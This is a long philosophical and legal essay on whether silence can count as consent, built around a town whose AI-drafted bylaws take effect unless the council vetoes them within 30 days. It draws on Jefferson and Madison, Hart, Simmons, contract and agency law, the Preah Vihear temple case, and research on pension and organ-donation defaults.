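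Jefferson's 19-year calculation assumes that a majority can bind everyone else. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes had no say in it and may live under it for the full 19 years. So even on Jefferson's assumptions, an expiry date does not ensure that everyone had a say in the laws they live under.

Jefferson expects the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law, and so is just as free as if the law had an expiry date. Hobbes had argued in much this way that a sovereign is not subject to the law, since anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is free already. Jefferson replies that the objection already concedes the right he is claiming, because it offers repeal as an equivalent. He then denies that repeal is an equivalent. It might be if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but he thinks no form of government achieves this,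 for these reasons:

- The people cannot assemble themselves.
- Their representation is unequal and defective.
- Various checks stand in the way of every legislative proposal.
- Factions take control of public councils.
- Bribery corrupts those councils, and personal interests lead members away from the interests of their constituents.

Obstacles to acting favor whatever happens when nobody acts. They protect a law that stays in force until someone repeals it, but work against one that lapses unless someone renews it. An unrepealed law may therefore be one that most people want, or one that most people dislike but cannot repeal. A renewed law has at least had enough support to overcome the obstacles.

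Jefferson's list applies only weakly to the council, which can meet when it likes and needs only a vote to act. Its main obstacle is the amount of reading, which Jefferson doesn't mention but his reasoning covers well enough. Under the town's rule, the outcome for a draft is the same whether the council likes it or is too busy to act on it.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied on 4 February 1790. He thought Jefferson's idea was a great one but doubted it would work, and he considered constitutions, debts and ordinary laws separately. He argued that a constitution that lapsed at intervals would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left with no government when the constitution expired. Debts, he added, sometimes pay for things that benefit later generations, such as driving off an invader, and those generations can fairly be expected to repay them.

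Ordinary laws are the nearest thing to the town's bylaws. Madison points out that most property rights depend on them. If they all ended on a fixed date, people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones, and property would lose value as the date approached. The uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd.

Madison accepts Jefferson's practical point that, because legislating is difficult, a power to repeal a law protects people less well against oppression than a chance to reject it when it expires. But the same difficulty could prevent a legislature from renewing a law that everybody needs, so expiry dates protect people poorly against anarchy. Both men agree that legislating is difficult, which weakens the clerk's case because it makes inaction weak evidence of what people want. They disagree over whether it is worse to keep bad laws by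 accident or to lose good ones.

The force of Madison's objection depends on what happens when the council fails to act. If the town required the council to approve every new draft, but the old bylaws continued when it didn't act, his fear of anarchy would hardly apply. If every bylaw also lapsed after five years, the council would have 400 renewals to consider each year as well as 400 new drafts, and a missed deadline could leave the town without a fire code. Madison's objection would then be serious. A busy council might also renew all 400 bylaws in a single vote, and we would learn little more about its wishes than we do from its silence.

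A scheduled review is a possible middle course, since the law can remain in force while people decide whether to change it. Jefferson recommended something like this in an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, where he asked that the constitution provide for its own revision at stated periods. He still considered nineteen years the natural interval.

Madison's other argument is more ambitious. He holds that a majority's power to bind the minority comes from an agreement people make for convenience, not from the law of nature. In strict theory, everyone has to assent to majority rule before it can bind them, but people born into a society never took part in that agreement. If they cannot assent tacitly, Madison argues, the society must either pass every law again unanimously as new members come of age or get each new member's express assent to majority rule. He concludes that it may be impossible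 to do without tacit assent altogether, and that we may infer it "where no positive dissent appears".

This argument works well against Jefferson, whose 19-year limit on laws depends on the majority's right to bind everyone. He cannot demand express consent to every old law while taking majority rule for granted. But Madison has shown only that his theory of majority rule needs people to assent tacitly, not that anybody does. A critic could conclude instead that majority rule has some other basis, such as the fairness of giving each person an equal vote. Madison also admits that the doctrine of tacit assent can be dangerous, but he thinks well-designed government can reduce the danger more easily than it could cope with laws that keep expiring.

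Even if Madison is right about majority rule, his argument doesn't cover the town's case. It would bind the resident to what a majority decides, but no majority of the council ever decided anything about the drafts. For the clerk to be right, the residents must also have assented to a rule that the council's silence counts as its decision. Madison's argument from necessity can't show that they did, because societies can function without such a rule. Kingsland's council, for instance, voted on its ordinance even though a chatbot had drafted it.

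### Hart's general

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), considers when inaction expresses somebody's will. He is criticising the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who thought that laws were a sovereign's orders, backed by threats. Austin, like Hobbes, had to explain why customs could be law. He thought that when judges enforce a custom and the sovereign could interfere but does not, the sovereign has tacitly ordered it.

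Hart illustrates the idea with a sergeant who orders his men to do menial chores and punishes them if they disobey. The general finds out and lets this continue, although the sergeant would have stopped if the general had told him to. It seems natural to say that the general has silently ordered the chores himself.

Hart replies that even in so simple a case, the general's failure to intervene does not necessarily show that he wanted the work done. He may only have wanted to placate a valued sergeant, while hoping that the men would find some way to avoid the work. We might sometimes be right to infer that he wanted it done, but an important part of our evidence would be that he knew of the orders, had time to consider them, and decided to do nothing. Hart thinks one can rarely say this of a modern legislature, and even more rarely of an electorate, because they hardly ever consider the customs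 that courts apply.

Hart makes the same objection to the view that old statutes remain law because the present legislature silently approves of them. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes, contrary to the Witchcraft Act of 1735. Hart thinks it absurd to explain her conviction by a tacit order from the Parliament of 1944. Courts enforce a Victorian statute unless a later Parliament has repealed it, without asking what the present Parliament wishes. They follow an accepted rule about whose enactments count as law, and the rule covers dead legislators as well as living ones. Hart compares this to a tournament in which the first umpire's decisions still count towards the result after a new umpire takes over.

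This lets the clerk explain why the bylaw is law, but it does not settle who agreed to it, which is what the resident asked. The bylaw is law because the town accepts a rule that drafts take effect after 30 days unless the council strikes them out. That can be true even if nobody on the council understood the draft. Hart suspects that many members of parliament vote for sections of finance acts without knowing what they mean, and those sections are still law.

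The council does better on Hart's test than Parliament does with old customs, because it officially receives every draft, with a deadline. But it can know that a draft exists without knowing what is in it. A general who knew only that his sergeant gave a lot of orders would not know about the fatigues. Thirty days is plenty of time to consider one 40-page draft, but probably not the 33 open on an average day. If nobody opened a draft, the council cannot have decided to leave it alone.

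So the test is likely to give different results for different bylaws. Suppose the minutes show that the councillors discussed a draft on noise, argued about the size of the fines, and moved on. Their silence is then good evidence that they were willing to have the bylaw, though some may have had a motive like the general's and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the colleague who bought the system. The evidence is weaker if only two members had read the draft. Unlike the general, who is one person, the council acts by vote, so what two of its nine members knew does not show that the council as a whole decided anything.

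The test is easier to pass for the drafting system as a whole, because every councillor knows the system exists and the council has had five years to think about it. But the system is harder for the council to refuse than a single draft, and the clerk needs the council to have had both the knowledge and the power to refuse. The council is most likely to have had both for drafts it discussed before the deadline, so the resident could reasonably ask to see the minutes for those 30 days.

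## The conditions under which silence is an act of consent

The minutes will help the resident only if there is a test for when a silent council has consented. Simmons first published one in *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976) and revised it for his 1979 book. He begins with a case in which silence is clearly consent. At the end of a company board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Nobody does. Simmons holds that the members have now given Jones a new right to move the meeting and have taken on a duty to attend on Tuesday.

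This unused veto does amount to consent, and it binds the members as fully as if they had all voted aye. Their silence has meaning because they were invited to object. Pettit similarly argues in *Two Concepts of Free Speech* that where the law protects people's right to speak, others can learn a lot from their silence.

### Simmons's five conditions

Simmons thinks that silence like the board's is a sign of consent only under these conditions:

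1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it. This excludes a member who was asleep or did not grasp what was going on.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object. This excludes a member who kept quiet because she didn't understand the procedure.
3. The person knows when the period ends. This excludes a member who meant to object later and thought there was still time.
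4. Objecting is reasonably easy. This excludes a board whose traditions let members dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person. This excludes a board whose chairman is also the local magistrate and sends objectors to prison.

Simmons admits he cannot draw these lines precisely. A member who is nervous about speaking to Jones, or who fears losing a lift to the station, still consents by keeping quiet. Simmons also admits that a terrified silence could be described as genuine consent that doesn't bind, though he prefers to say it isn't consent. On either description, the clerk's silence creates no obligation.

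Simmons allows one exception to these conditions, for people who confirm that they meant their silence as consent. He thinks such confirmation is rarely available for consent to a government, but nine councillors could easily give it.

### Acts and attitudes

The board's silence is a sign of consent, whereas what Locke's traveller does at most implies consent. Simmons finds that modern writers also confuse the two. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that an average voter may register and vote without intending to consent to anything.

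Simmons thinks Plamenatz's claim sounds right because people also use "consent" for an attitude of approval, and it would be odd to vote for a candidate without approving of her holding office. But approval by itself changes nobody's rights. Simmons uses this distinction to reject a popular objection to tacit consent, which is that spies and outlaws live in a country but cannot have consented to a government they are working against. Their disapproval of the government doesn't settle whether they ever consented to it, since people can consent to things they hate, even insincerely.

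The same goes for the council. A councillor who often complains about the drafting system may still have consented to a draft that she read and let pass. A colleague who loves the system but spent those 30 days in hospital has not consented to that draft. So neither the clerk nor the resident gains much by citing how the council feels about the system.

Simmons's definition also limits consent to actions in areas where normally only the consenting person is free to act. Board members control their own Tuesday mornings, so they can consent to a meeting then. The council controls whether a draft becomes a bylaw, but the resident pays the fine, so the council's silence may not count as the resident's consent. Simmons quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about a judge who said that the English obey only laws with their "virtual consent". Bentham imagines the ruler of Morocco telling his subjects the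 same thing, on the grounds that he makes all their laws as their virtual representative.

### A state of mind, a communication or both

Simmons requires both an intention to consent and some expression of it. Philosophers have since disagreed, mostly in discussions of sex and medicine, about whether consent needs both. The answer affects whether silence can be an act of consent.

According to the mental view, consent is entirely a state of mind, which its defenders describe, for instance, as intending that the other person go ahead or as waiving one's complaint if they do. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise exists only if the promisor communicates it, but they deny this of consent. On their view, the council's silence is only evidence of consent. The councillors consented if they had decided to let a draft through, whether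 or not anyone could tell, but no procedure could turn their silence into consent if they never opened the draft.

The behavioural view holds that consent requires some outward behaviour. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, defends a version on which high-stakes consent requires communication. He discusses two shy people who are both willing to have sex but never say so, one of whom assumes that the other would refuse if she were unwilling. Dougherty concludes that the sex is not consensual, because failing to protest is too ambiguous to be consent, but that it is much less wrong than sex against someone's will. His argument needn't count against Simmons's board, since Jones's question removes most of the ambiguity. It is more of a problem for the council, whose silence might mean that it liked a draft or never got to it.

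Victor Tadros takes a position in between. As Dougherty explains it, Tadros thinks consent requires only an attempt to communicate, so a person can consent even if the message never arrives. A councillor who lets the deadline pass as her way of telling the town to go ahead has made such an attempt, but one who forgot the deadline has not.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, argues that consent doesn't require even an attempt to communicate it. He imagines seeing his estranged son on a security camera, taking money from his car. He can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks this decision is consent. But he calls consent defective if the person who benefits from it is not sensitive to the consenter's state of mind, and he thinks defective consent leaves something owed, such as an apology or an explanation. The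 town's 30-day timer is only partly sensitive to the council's wishes, because a veto stops it but it runs out in the same way whether the council is willing or absent.

Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, starts from what consent is for. Suppose Arnold wants an operation that he doesn't strictly need, and Beth, a conscientious surgeon, worries that he may not really want it. If only Arnold's state of mind could make the operation permissible, no form he signed would assure Beth that she had his permission, and she might reasonably decline. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent must be enough, even when a person doesn't intend to consent. She adds these limits:

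- People in the community must generally know that the behaviour communicates consent.
- They must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue cost.
- The recipient cannot rely on the behaviour if her own best evidence undermines it.

Of these theories, Bolinger's supports the clerk most, because everyone in the town knows what 30 days of silence will do. But she considers the burden of avoiding a signal over a lifetime, not on a single occasion. The council can veto a single draft with one vote. To avoid ever staying silent about a draft it doesn't want, it would have to read 16,000 pages a year, or else veto every draft it hadn't read and leave the town with ageing bylaws. Bolinger also thinks that a signal must be easier to avoid when the right at stake is more important. Silence might therefore count as consent to a bylaw on rubbish collection but not to one that lets officials search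 people's homes.

Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, thinks the dispute wrongly assumes that only one thing can serve as consent. Acting against people's will can wrong them, and so can taking an unjustified risk of doing so, even if they turn out to have been willing. A willing state of mind removes the first objection and suitable behaviour removes the second, so the person acting may need both. Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, also distinguishes several kinds of consent, but holds that any one of three is enough to prevent liability.

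Keiser's approach seems the most useful for the town because it splits the clerk's claim into two questions that have different evidence. One is whether the councillors were willing to have the bylaw, and the other is whether the town's procedures gave it good enough reason to treat them as willing. The town could have acted badly on the second count even if every councillor would have liked the draft.

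### Consent without the intention to consent

Simmons considers it a "patent absurdity" that anyone could give binding consent unintentionally. Consent theory appeals to people because it protects them from acquiring political duties unknowingly, and he thinks it would lose this appeal if people could consent by accident.

Edward disagrees in *Unintentional Consent*, using a variation on the boardroom case. One member starts daydreaming before the end and misses a clear announcement. When he later hears about the Tuesday meeting, a colleague tells him that he didn't object, so he consented and has to be there. Edward finds nothing extraordinary in that reply. The case differs from signing a contract without reading the small print, because someone who signs intends to consent to the document, while the daydreamer didn't intend to consent to anything.

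Edward thinks another rule could protect people just as well, namely that they consent only if they are responsible for giving the sign. The daydreamer is responsible because he could have paid attention. Edward also points out that even if nobody should acquire political duties by accident, accidental consent might still create other duties, such as a duty to attend a meeting.

Puryear's party guest heard the rule before forgetting the time, but Edward, the daydreamer, never heard it. He probably should still turn up on Tuesday, but this may be because his colleagues have rearranged their week in reliance on his silence, and it would be unfair to make them bear the consequences of his inattention. His duty would then come from fairness rather than consent, like that of Simmons's baseball player. The difference hardly matters for a board meeting, but it matters to the clerk, who wants to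 say that the council agreed to the bylaw and not merely that it is too late to complain.

Even if Edward is right, the clerk has to show that the councillors were responsible for missing a draft. The daydreamer had to listen for perhaps half a minute, but a councillor who missed one draft because she was reading the other 32 was not inattentive in the same way. What the town knew also matters. Bolinger holds that if a stranger wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand, the auctioneer may record a bid unless he can tell that she doesn't understand the gesture. A clerk who can see from the access log that nobody opened a draft is like an auctioneer who can tell that the stranger doesn't understand.

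Bolinger expects accidental consent to matter fairly rarely, partly because people who notice a misunderstanding can withdraw their consent from then on. The council cannot do this once the 30 days are over.

### The five conditions in the town

On paper, the town meets all of Simmons's conditions, except perhaps the requirement that the period for objecting be reasonably long. The rule is public, every draft has a fixed deadline, and the council can stop a draft with a vote, which leaves the old bylaws in force.

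The town best meets the condition of a clear deadline, though on an average day 33 deadlines are running at once. Every councillor knows that silence lets drafts through, but whether she knows that a particular draft is waiting depends on how the town notifies her. A weekly list of titles and dates would probably be enough, while a shared folder that slowly fills up might not be.

It is much less clear that the council has a reasonable time to object. Jones's proposal was a single sentence, and his colleagues needed only a few seconds to consider it. A councillor who tried to keep up with every draft would have less than a day for each. If the nine members divided the drafts, each would have about eight days per draft. That seems workable, but the other eight would then be relying on one member's reading and report of each bylaw. The resident would need to know whether the members divide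 the work like this and whether they report to each other.

Vetoing a draft is also harder than objecting on Jones's board, where any member can object just by speaking. A councillor has to propose a motion and presumably find four colleagues to vote for it, and if the council meets once a month, she may have only one meeting at which to try. If four councillors argued against a draft but couldn't find a fifth, the record would show no veto, even though nearly half the council had openly refused consent.

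Some members may find it harder to speak up than others. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that speakers are entitled to assume, unless they have reason not to, that a silent listener accepts what they say. Lackey replies in *Silence and Objecting* (2018) that this ignores power and oppression, and that for many people objecting is a luxury. A new councillor who needs her senior colleagues' support may be in this position. Simmons would count ordinary nervousness as too slight to matter, so whether her silence is consent depends on what happens to councillors who object.

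The consequences of a veto are usually mild, unless the old bylaw has become unworkable.

None of the five tests covers the content of the proposal, so a council could pass them all on a draft it had never opened. Simmons didn't need to mention content in the boardroom case, because anyone who heard Jones knew what he was proposing. But he also says that people must consent knowingly. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives an example of why this matters. Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, so when he says yes, he has not consented to a kiss. A councillor who has read only a draft's title and summary understands more of what is proposed than Ezra does, but she may still have missed an important clause.

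We could handle this uncertainty by presuming consent until evidence rebuts the presumption, as Davis (2017) does in his reading of Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*. The clerk could then rely on the absence of a veto unless the resident produced evidence that nobody had read the draft. That would be fair for a council with a handful of drafts a year, but a council with 400 would often miss one. Since the town holds the minutes and access logs needed to settle the matter, it seems more reasonable to ask the clerk to produce them.

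### Agreeing in advance that silence means yes

The councillors might try to avoid all this by agreeing at the start that their silence will count as a yes. Many assemblies have such a rule. Hampden-Sydney College's sample scripts for faculty meetings have the chair say "without objection", pause, and declare a motion adopted. Edward argues that a prior agreement can even make accidental consent possible. If people join a board on the express terms that silence counts as consent whatever they intend, they have used their power of consent to create that rule. A councillor who takes office knowing the 30-day rule has done something similar.

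Such an agreement can settle what silence means. A councillor who accepted it could not later say she didn't know what would happen if she did nothing. But it cannot guarantee that she will have enough time to consider a particular draft, or that the consequences of refusing it will be bearable, because both vary from draft to draft. Even Edward's imagined contract applies only when the chairman has made the proposal clearly and invited objections. If he mumbled, the members could accept the rule about silence and still deny that they had consented.

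Under a more ambitious agreement, the councillors would consent now to whatever the system later drafts. Rousseau's objection to consenting in advance applies here. Daria and Ezra's misunderstanding suggests a further difficulty, since the councillors cannot know even roughly what they are accepting. They could more plausibly consent in advance to drafts of a familiar kind.

Suppose that in the first year the system drafts bylaws on parking, noise and rubbish, and the councillors agree that silence will count as consent to these. In the fourth year it drafts a bylaw that lets officials close a business without a hearing. The agreement may be worded broadly enough to cover this draft, but the reason for making it no longer applies. Relying on silence was sensible when a mistake meant a badly placed parking bay, but on Bolinger's view a more serious measure needs a signal that people are less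 likely to give by accident. A large rise in the number of drafts would weaken the agreement in the same way, even if every draft were still about parking.

The agreement to count silence as consent applies least well to drafts that change the veto itself. If the system proposed to cut the period for objections from 30 days to three, and silence counted as a yes, the council could lose most of its power to object by missing one deadline. Its members agreed to let silence count because they expected to have 30 days to object. They could protect themselves by always requiring a vote on certain kinds of draft, starting with any that changes the veto.

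## Silence in law and in opt-out schemes

Even if the council had to vote on some drafts, the clerk would still rely on silence for the rest. Judges face the same problem when someone ignores an offer, an invoice or a map and later denies having agreed to it. Their rules are stricter than the saying that silence gives consent. Employers, health services and subscription sellers also run schemes that count silence as consent, and researchers have measured how people behave in some of them.

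### The maxim and its two qualifications

The saying that silence means consent comes from a maxim of medieval church law, *qui tacet consentire videtur*, "whoever is silent seems to agree". Later lawyers inherited both this maxim and a more cautious Roman law text by the jurist Paulus, who wrote that a silent person neither admits nor denies a thing.

Thomas More relied on the maxim that silence gives consent at his treason trial in 1535. He had refused to say whether he accepted Henry VIII as head of the church in England, and he argued that his silence, if it meant anything, meant agreement. This was an odd use of the maxim, because More did not agree and his judges are unlikely to have thought he did. He kept quiet because an honest answer could have led to his execution.

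A longer version of the maxim adds *si loqui debuisset ac potuisset*, "if he ought to have spoken and was able to". The words "able to" exclude people who are absent or unaware, and probably also people in More's position, who would face terrible consequences for speaking. They largely overlap with most of Simmons's five conditions. "Ought to" requires a reason why the other side could expect an answer. If a stranger writes to Ana that he will park in her driveway unless she replies, she could easily reply, but she doesn't owe him an answer, so her silence doesn't give him permission.

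The town's rule gives the council a power to object, but it's less clear that the council has a duty to use it. Perhaps councillors take office on the understanding that they will check the drafts, so residents can expect them to object to a bad one. But if the council had a duty to check the drafts and never opened them, it neglected that duty, and its neglect would be a weak reason for the clerk to give in defence of a fine.

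### Silence as acceptance of an offer

In contract law, silence does not normally count as accepting an offer. Acceptance by conduct needs "something more than mere silence", according to *Communication By Conduct Implied Contracts*. If silence were enough, anyone could burden strangers with having to decline offers.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, allows exceptions in its section 69. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) lists three situations in which silence can be acceptance:

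1. Someone takes the benefit of services that they could have rejected, with reason to know that the other person expects payment. An example is a homeowner who watches a carpenter mend her porch.
2. The offer says that the recipient may accept without replying, and the recipient stays silent intending to accept.
3. Because of earlier dealings, it is reasonable to expect the recipient to speak up if they don't want to accept.

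The second exception looks closest to the town's rule, since everybody knows in advance what effect silence will have. But it also requires an intention to accept. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, explains that silence can have various causes and remains ambiguous even if the offer states that it will count as acceptance. By this test, a councillor accepts a draft she read and decided to let through, but not one she never opened. Puryear's party guest would not have accepted the cleaning charge either.

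The third exception helps the clerk more, because five years of drafts taking effect looks like a course of dealing. Earlier contact mattered in the American case *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*. A company's salesman took a shopkeeper's order for meal, and the company neither accepted nor rejected it. The salesman could have told the shopkeeper each week that the company was refusing the order, and the company could have written or telegraphed on any day. When the shopkeeper asked for delivery, he believed he had a contract. The court agreed that the company had taken too long and treated its silence as acceptance.

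This seems fair mostly because the company had invited the order and left the shopkeeper waiting. The company may never have decided to accept. The court's reason for holding it to the order is similar to the reason Edward's daydreamer should turn up on Tuesday, which is that other people had arranged their affairs around his silence. The company also had only one order to answer and knew what it contained.

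### Ratification by silence

Ana ratified her neighbour's unauthorised gravel order when she accepted it as hers. In agency law, he is the agent and she is the principal. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the standard definition, under which ratification gives his act effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Courts can find ratification even if the principal says nothing, when they learn what happened and let it stand. Courts do so more readily when an existing agent has exceeded their authority than when a stranger has acted.

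The principal must know the material facts, meaning those that would matter to the decision. In *King v. Rea*, a man had made a deal while claiming to be his brother's agent. The court would infer nothing from the brother's silence unless the brother fully understood the circumstances. But it also had the jury consider whether he knew enough that he should have found out the rest.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) has stricter wording. It makes a principal liable only if the principal, with full knowledge of all relevant events, made a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act. Doing nothing would probably not meet this standard unless the principal considered objecting and decided against it.

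The same court has nonetheless treated silence as evidence of approval. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.*, a company that handled student loans knew that people had sued its debt collectors over their calling practices. It did nothing to make the collectors comply with the law and did not object when they continued in later years. The court held that a jury could find the company had ratified the calls. The company had also kept benefiting from the collectors' work, so its silence wasn't the only evidence.

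These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and an AI system is not a legal person. Ratification therefore covers an AI system's acts only by analogy, or through a person or company that uses it to act. The analogy is still useful because it shows what a person would have to know before their silence made an AI agent's act their own.

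Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent order supplies costing up to $1,000, and the agent signs a two-year printer lease for $30,000. The lease appears in the weekly summary only as "printer arranged", and the owner does nothing. She hasn't ratified the lease, because she doesn't know its price or length. She would probably ratify it by reading the contract and then using the printer for three months.

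The difficult case is an owner who knows that the summary leaves out the terms and never opens the contract. The Restatement excuses principals who lacked material facts only if they didn't know they lacked them. An owner who knows she is missing something and lets the act stand anyway takes the risk. This is the clerk's best argument from agency law, since the councillors know which drafts they haven't read.

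But taking that risk may justify making the owner pay for the printer without showing that she wanted it or agreed to buy it. The Restatement also has a rule of estoppel for people who never authorised anything. If a person knows that others believe someone is acting for her and may rely on that belief, and she doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them, she may be liable to anyone who relies on it and loses as a result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, software can even form a contract for its user when no person has reviewed the terms. So the shop owner might have to pay without having ratified anything.

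These rules protect outsiders. A builder who put up a garage in reliance on a new bylaw could fairly complain if the council later said it had never read the bylaw. The resident, by contrast, relied on nobody's silence, and the town wants to use the council's silence against her.

Agency law also limits how much a principal can approve at once. An agent who wants permission to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as representing the other side in a deal with the principal, must disclose the facts that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. So advance consent would again cover only drafts of a familiar kind. A drafter that put an important clause on page 37 and left it out of the summary would also have failed to disclose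 it.

Ratification fits the town's case imperfectly because the veto comes before a draft takes effect, so there is normally no unauthorised act for the council to adopt. There would be one if the system had issued a zoning bylaw when the town had allowed it to draft only rules on parking and noise.

### The temple on the frontier

The best-known case on silence between states concerns Preah Vihear, a temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. A 1904 treaty between France and Siam (now Thailand) set the frontier in that area along the watershed. Siam asked French officers to map the border region, and in 1908 it received eleven maps, one of which put the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that this was a mistake, and that it could not lose the temple merely by failing to object.

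The International Court of Justice (1962) ruled against Thailand. It held that the delivery of the maps "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period" if Siam disagreed with them, and that Siam had acquiesced by not reacting for many years. The court quoted the maxim in its longer form, with both qualifications.

Much of the judgment concerns what Siamese officials knew. Thailand said that only minor officials had seen the maps. The court answered that a government which shows such maps only to minor officials does so at its own risk, and that the foreign minister and the interior minister had seen them anyway. The interior minister, Prince Damrong, had thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies of each map for provincial governors. The court also rejected Thailand's plea that it had been mistaken about the frontier, because the map plainly showed the temple on the Cambodian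 side and Siam had accepted the maps without investigating them.

Thailand surveyed the area itself in 1934–35 and concluded that the map line departed from the watershed, yet in 1937 its survey department produced another map showing the temple in Cambodia. Thailand did not raise the matter when it negotiated treaties with France in 1925 and 1937, and first raised it in 1958. The court inferred that Thailand had accepted the line even if it believed the line was wrong.

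Koo (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, wrote that neither the facts nor the law supported the grounds of the judgment. Even for someone who accepts the judgment, it matters that Siam did much more than keep quiet. It asked for the maps, thanked the French for them, requested more copies and went on using them. The clerk's case would be comparable if councillors had asked for a bylaw on noise, circulated the draft and thanked the people who ran the system.

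The court is harsher than contract law on a party that fails to check a document. This may be reasonable for frontiers, since neighbouring states need to know where they are and governments employ officials to check. The temple map was also a single document about a dispute that any interested reader could see. A council with 33 open drafts has more excuse for missing an error, but hardly for finding one and saying nothing for twenty years.

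In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, applied a similar test to customary international law, which arises from what states do and accept as law. It concluded that failure to react over time to a practice "may serve as evidence" that states accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. These conditions match the maxim's two qualifications. The word "evidence" is cautious, and close to what Hobbes wrote about the silent sovereign.

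| Area of law | When silence can count | What the silent party must know | How the town compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The person takes a benefit, intends silence as acceptance, or has earlier dealings that make an objection expected | What the offer is | Everyone knows the rule, but nobody can intend to accept a draft they don't know about |
| Agency | The principal learns of an unauthorised act and lets it stand | The material facts, or at least that some are missing | Councillors know which drafts they haven't read, but the drafts are not normally unauthorised |
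| Relations between states | The state can react, and the circumstances call for it | The claim or practice, though a state that doesn't look may bear the risk | The deadline is public, but 33 drafts are open at once |

All three tests depend on knowledge, as does Hart's example of the general who learns of his sergeant's orders. Under any of them, the clerk would need more than a record of zero vetoes.

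### Pension plans that enrol people automatically

Pension schemes sometimes show what a silent person would have done under a different rule, which court cases rarely do. Under automatic enrolment, a new employee joins the pension plan unless they opt out. An earlier paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues describes a study by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of a large American company that adopted automatic enrolment. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among newly hired employees than it would have been under the old rule, and 11 points higher overall.

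Employees could join or stay out under either rule, so a large group probably went along with the default. Their silence did not express a choice between joining the plan and staying out. It may still have been consent if they understood the rule and were content to let their employer decide, but we cannot tell from the enrolment figures how many did.

People do not accept every default, however. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a plan that took 12 percent of employees' income unless they chose otherwise, far more than the plans in earlier research. A year after being hired, only 25 percent of employees had kept that rate.

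Other plans raise contributions every year unless the employee objects. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) looked at 21 such plans and found that only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase. Acceptance fell to 36 percent at the second and 29 percent at the third. At Vanguard, a large plan administrator, acceptance was about 60 percent in each of the first three years.

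Choi and colleagues also measured how much automatic policies add to saving in the long run. At nine firms, they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after such a policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6 percent of income. One reason is that employees who had to enrol themselves often did so later and caught up. Many people also left their jobs early and cashed out their savings. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but the result suggests that a default can affect people's first response more than what they eventually do.

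These results partly support the clerk, since they show that people will object when a default costs them enough and objecting is easy. But an employee sees the contribution leave her pay every month and can change it later, while a councillor who missed a draft may hear nothing more about it until the town fines somebody, long after the 30 days have passed.

### Organ donation and having to answer

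In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. One group read that they would not be donors unless they changed this, and 42 percent chose to donate. Another group read that they would be donors unless they changed it, and 82 percent remained donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 percent said yes.

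In the first group 42 percent actively said yes, and in the second 18 percent actively said no, so if the groups were alike, about 40 percent would have followed the default under either rule. Most of this 40 percent would probably have agreed if asked, because the people who had to answer said yes so often. Their silence under the opt-out rule was therefore a good guide to their answer, even though they would also have been silent under the opt-in rule. The exact numbers deserve little weight because each group had only about 54 people.

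The 79 percent, though, is evidence of hypothetical consent, not tacit consent. Requiring everyone to answer avoids this problem, and it can work outside the laboratory too. When an American company required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under ordinary sign-up, according to a 2009 paper by the economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues. For the town, a required answer would mean a vote on every draft, which would produce express consent. But a councillor can vote yes on a draft she hasn't read, just as she can let one pass unread.

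Defaults affect choices well beyond pensions and organ donation. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and found that making an option the default increased how often people took it by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect by the standards of psychology. The effect varied a great deal between studies, and was larger where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. A councillor who assumes that the system wouldn't propose a bad bylaw is treating the draft as a recommendation.

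Many countries now allow doctors to take organs from people who died without opting out. Supporters often say that such schemes presume consent. The philosopher Ben Saunders rejects this description because he thinks consent is an act, not an attitude that officials could guess at. But he doesn't think this defeats opt-out schemes, since failing to opt out may be an act of tacit consent. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh also accepts that silence about donation can be actual and valid consent under certain conditions. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether real schemes meet those conditions.

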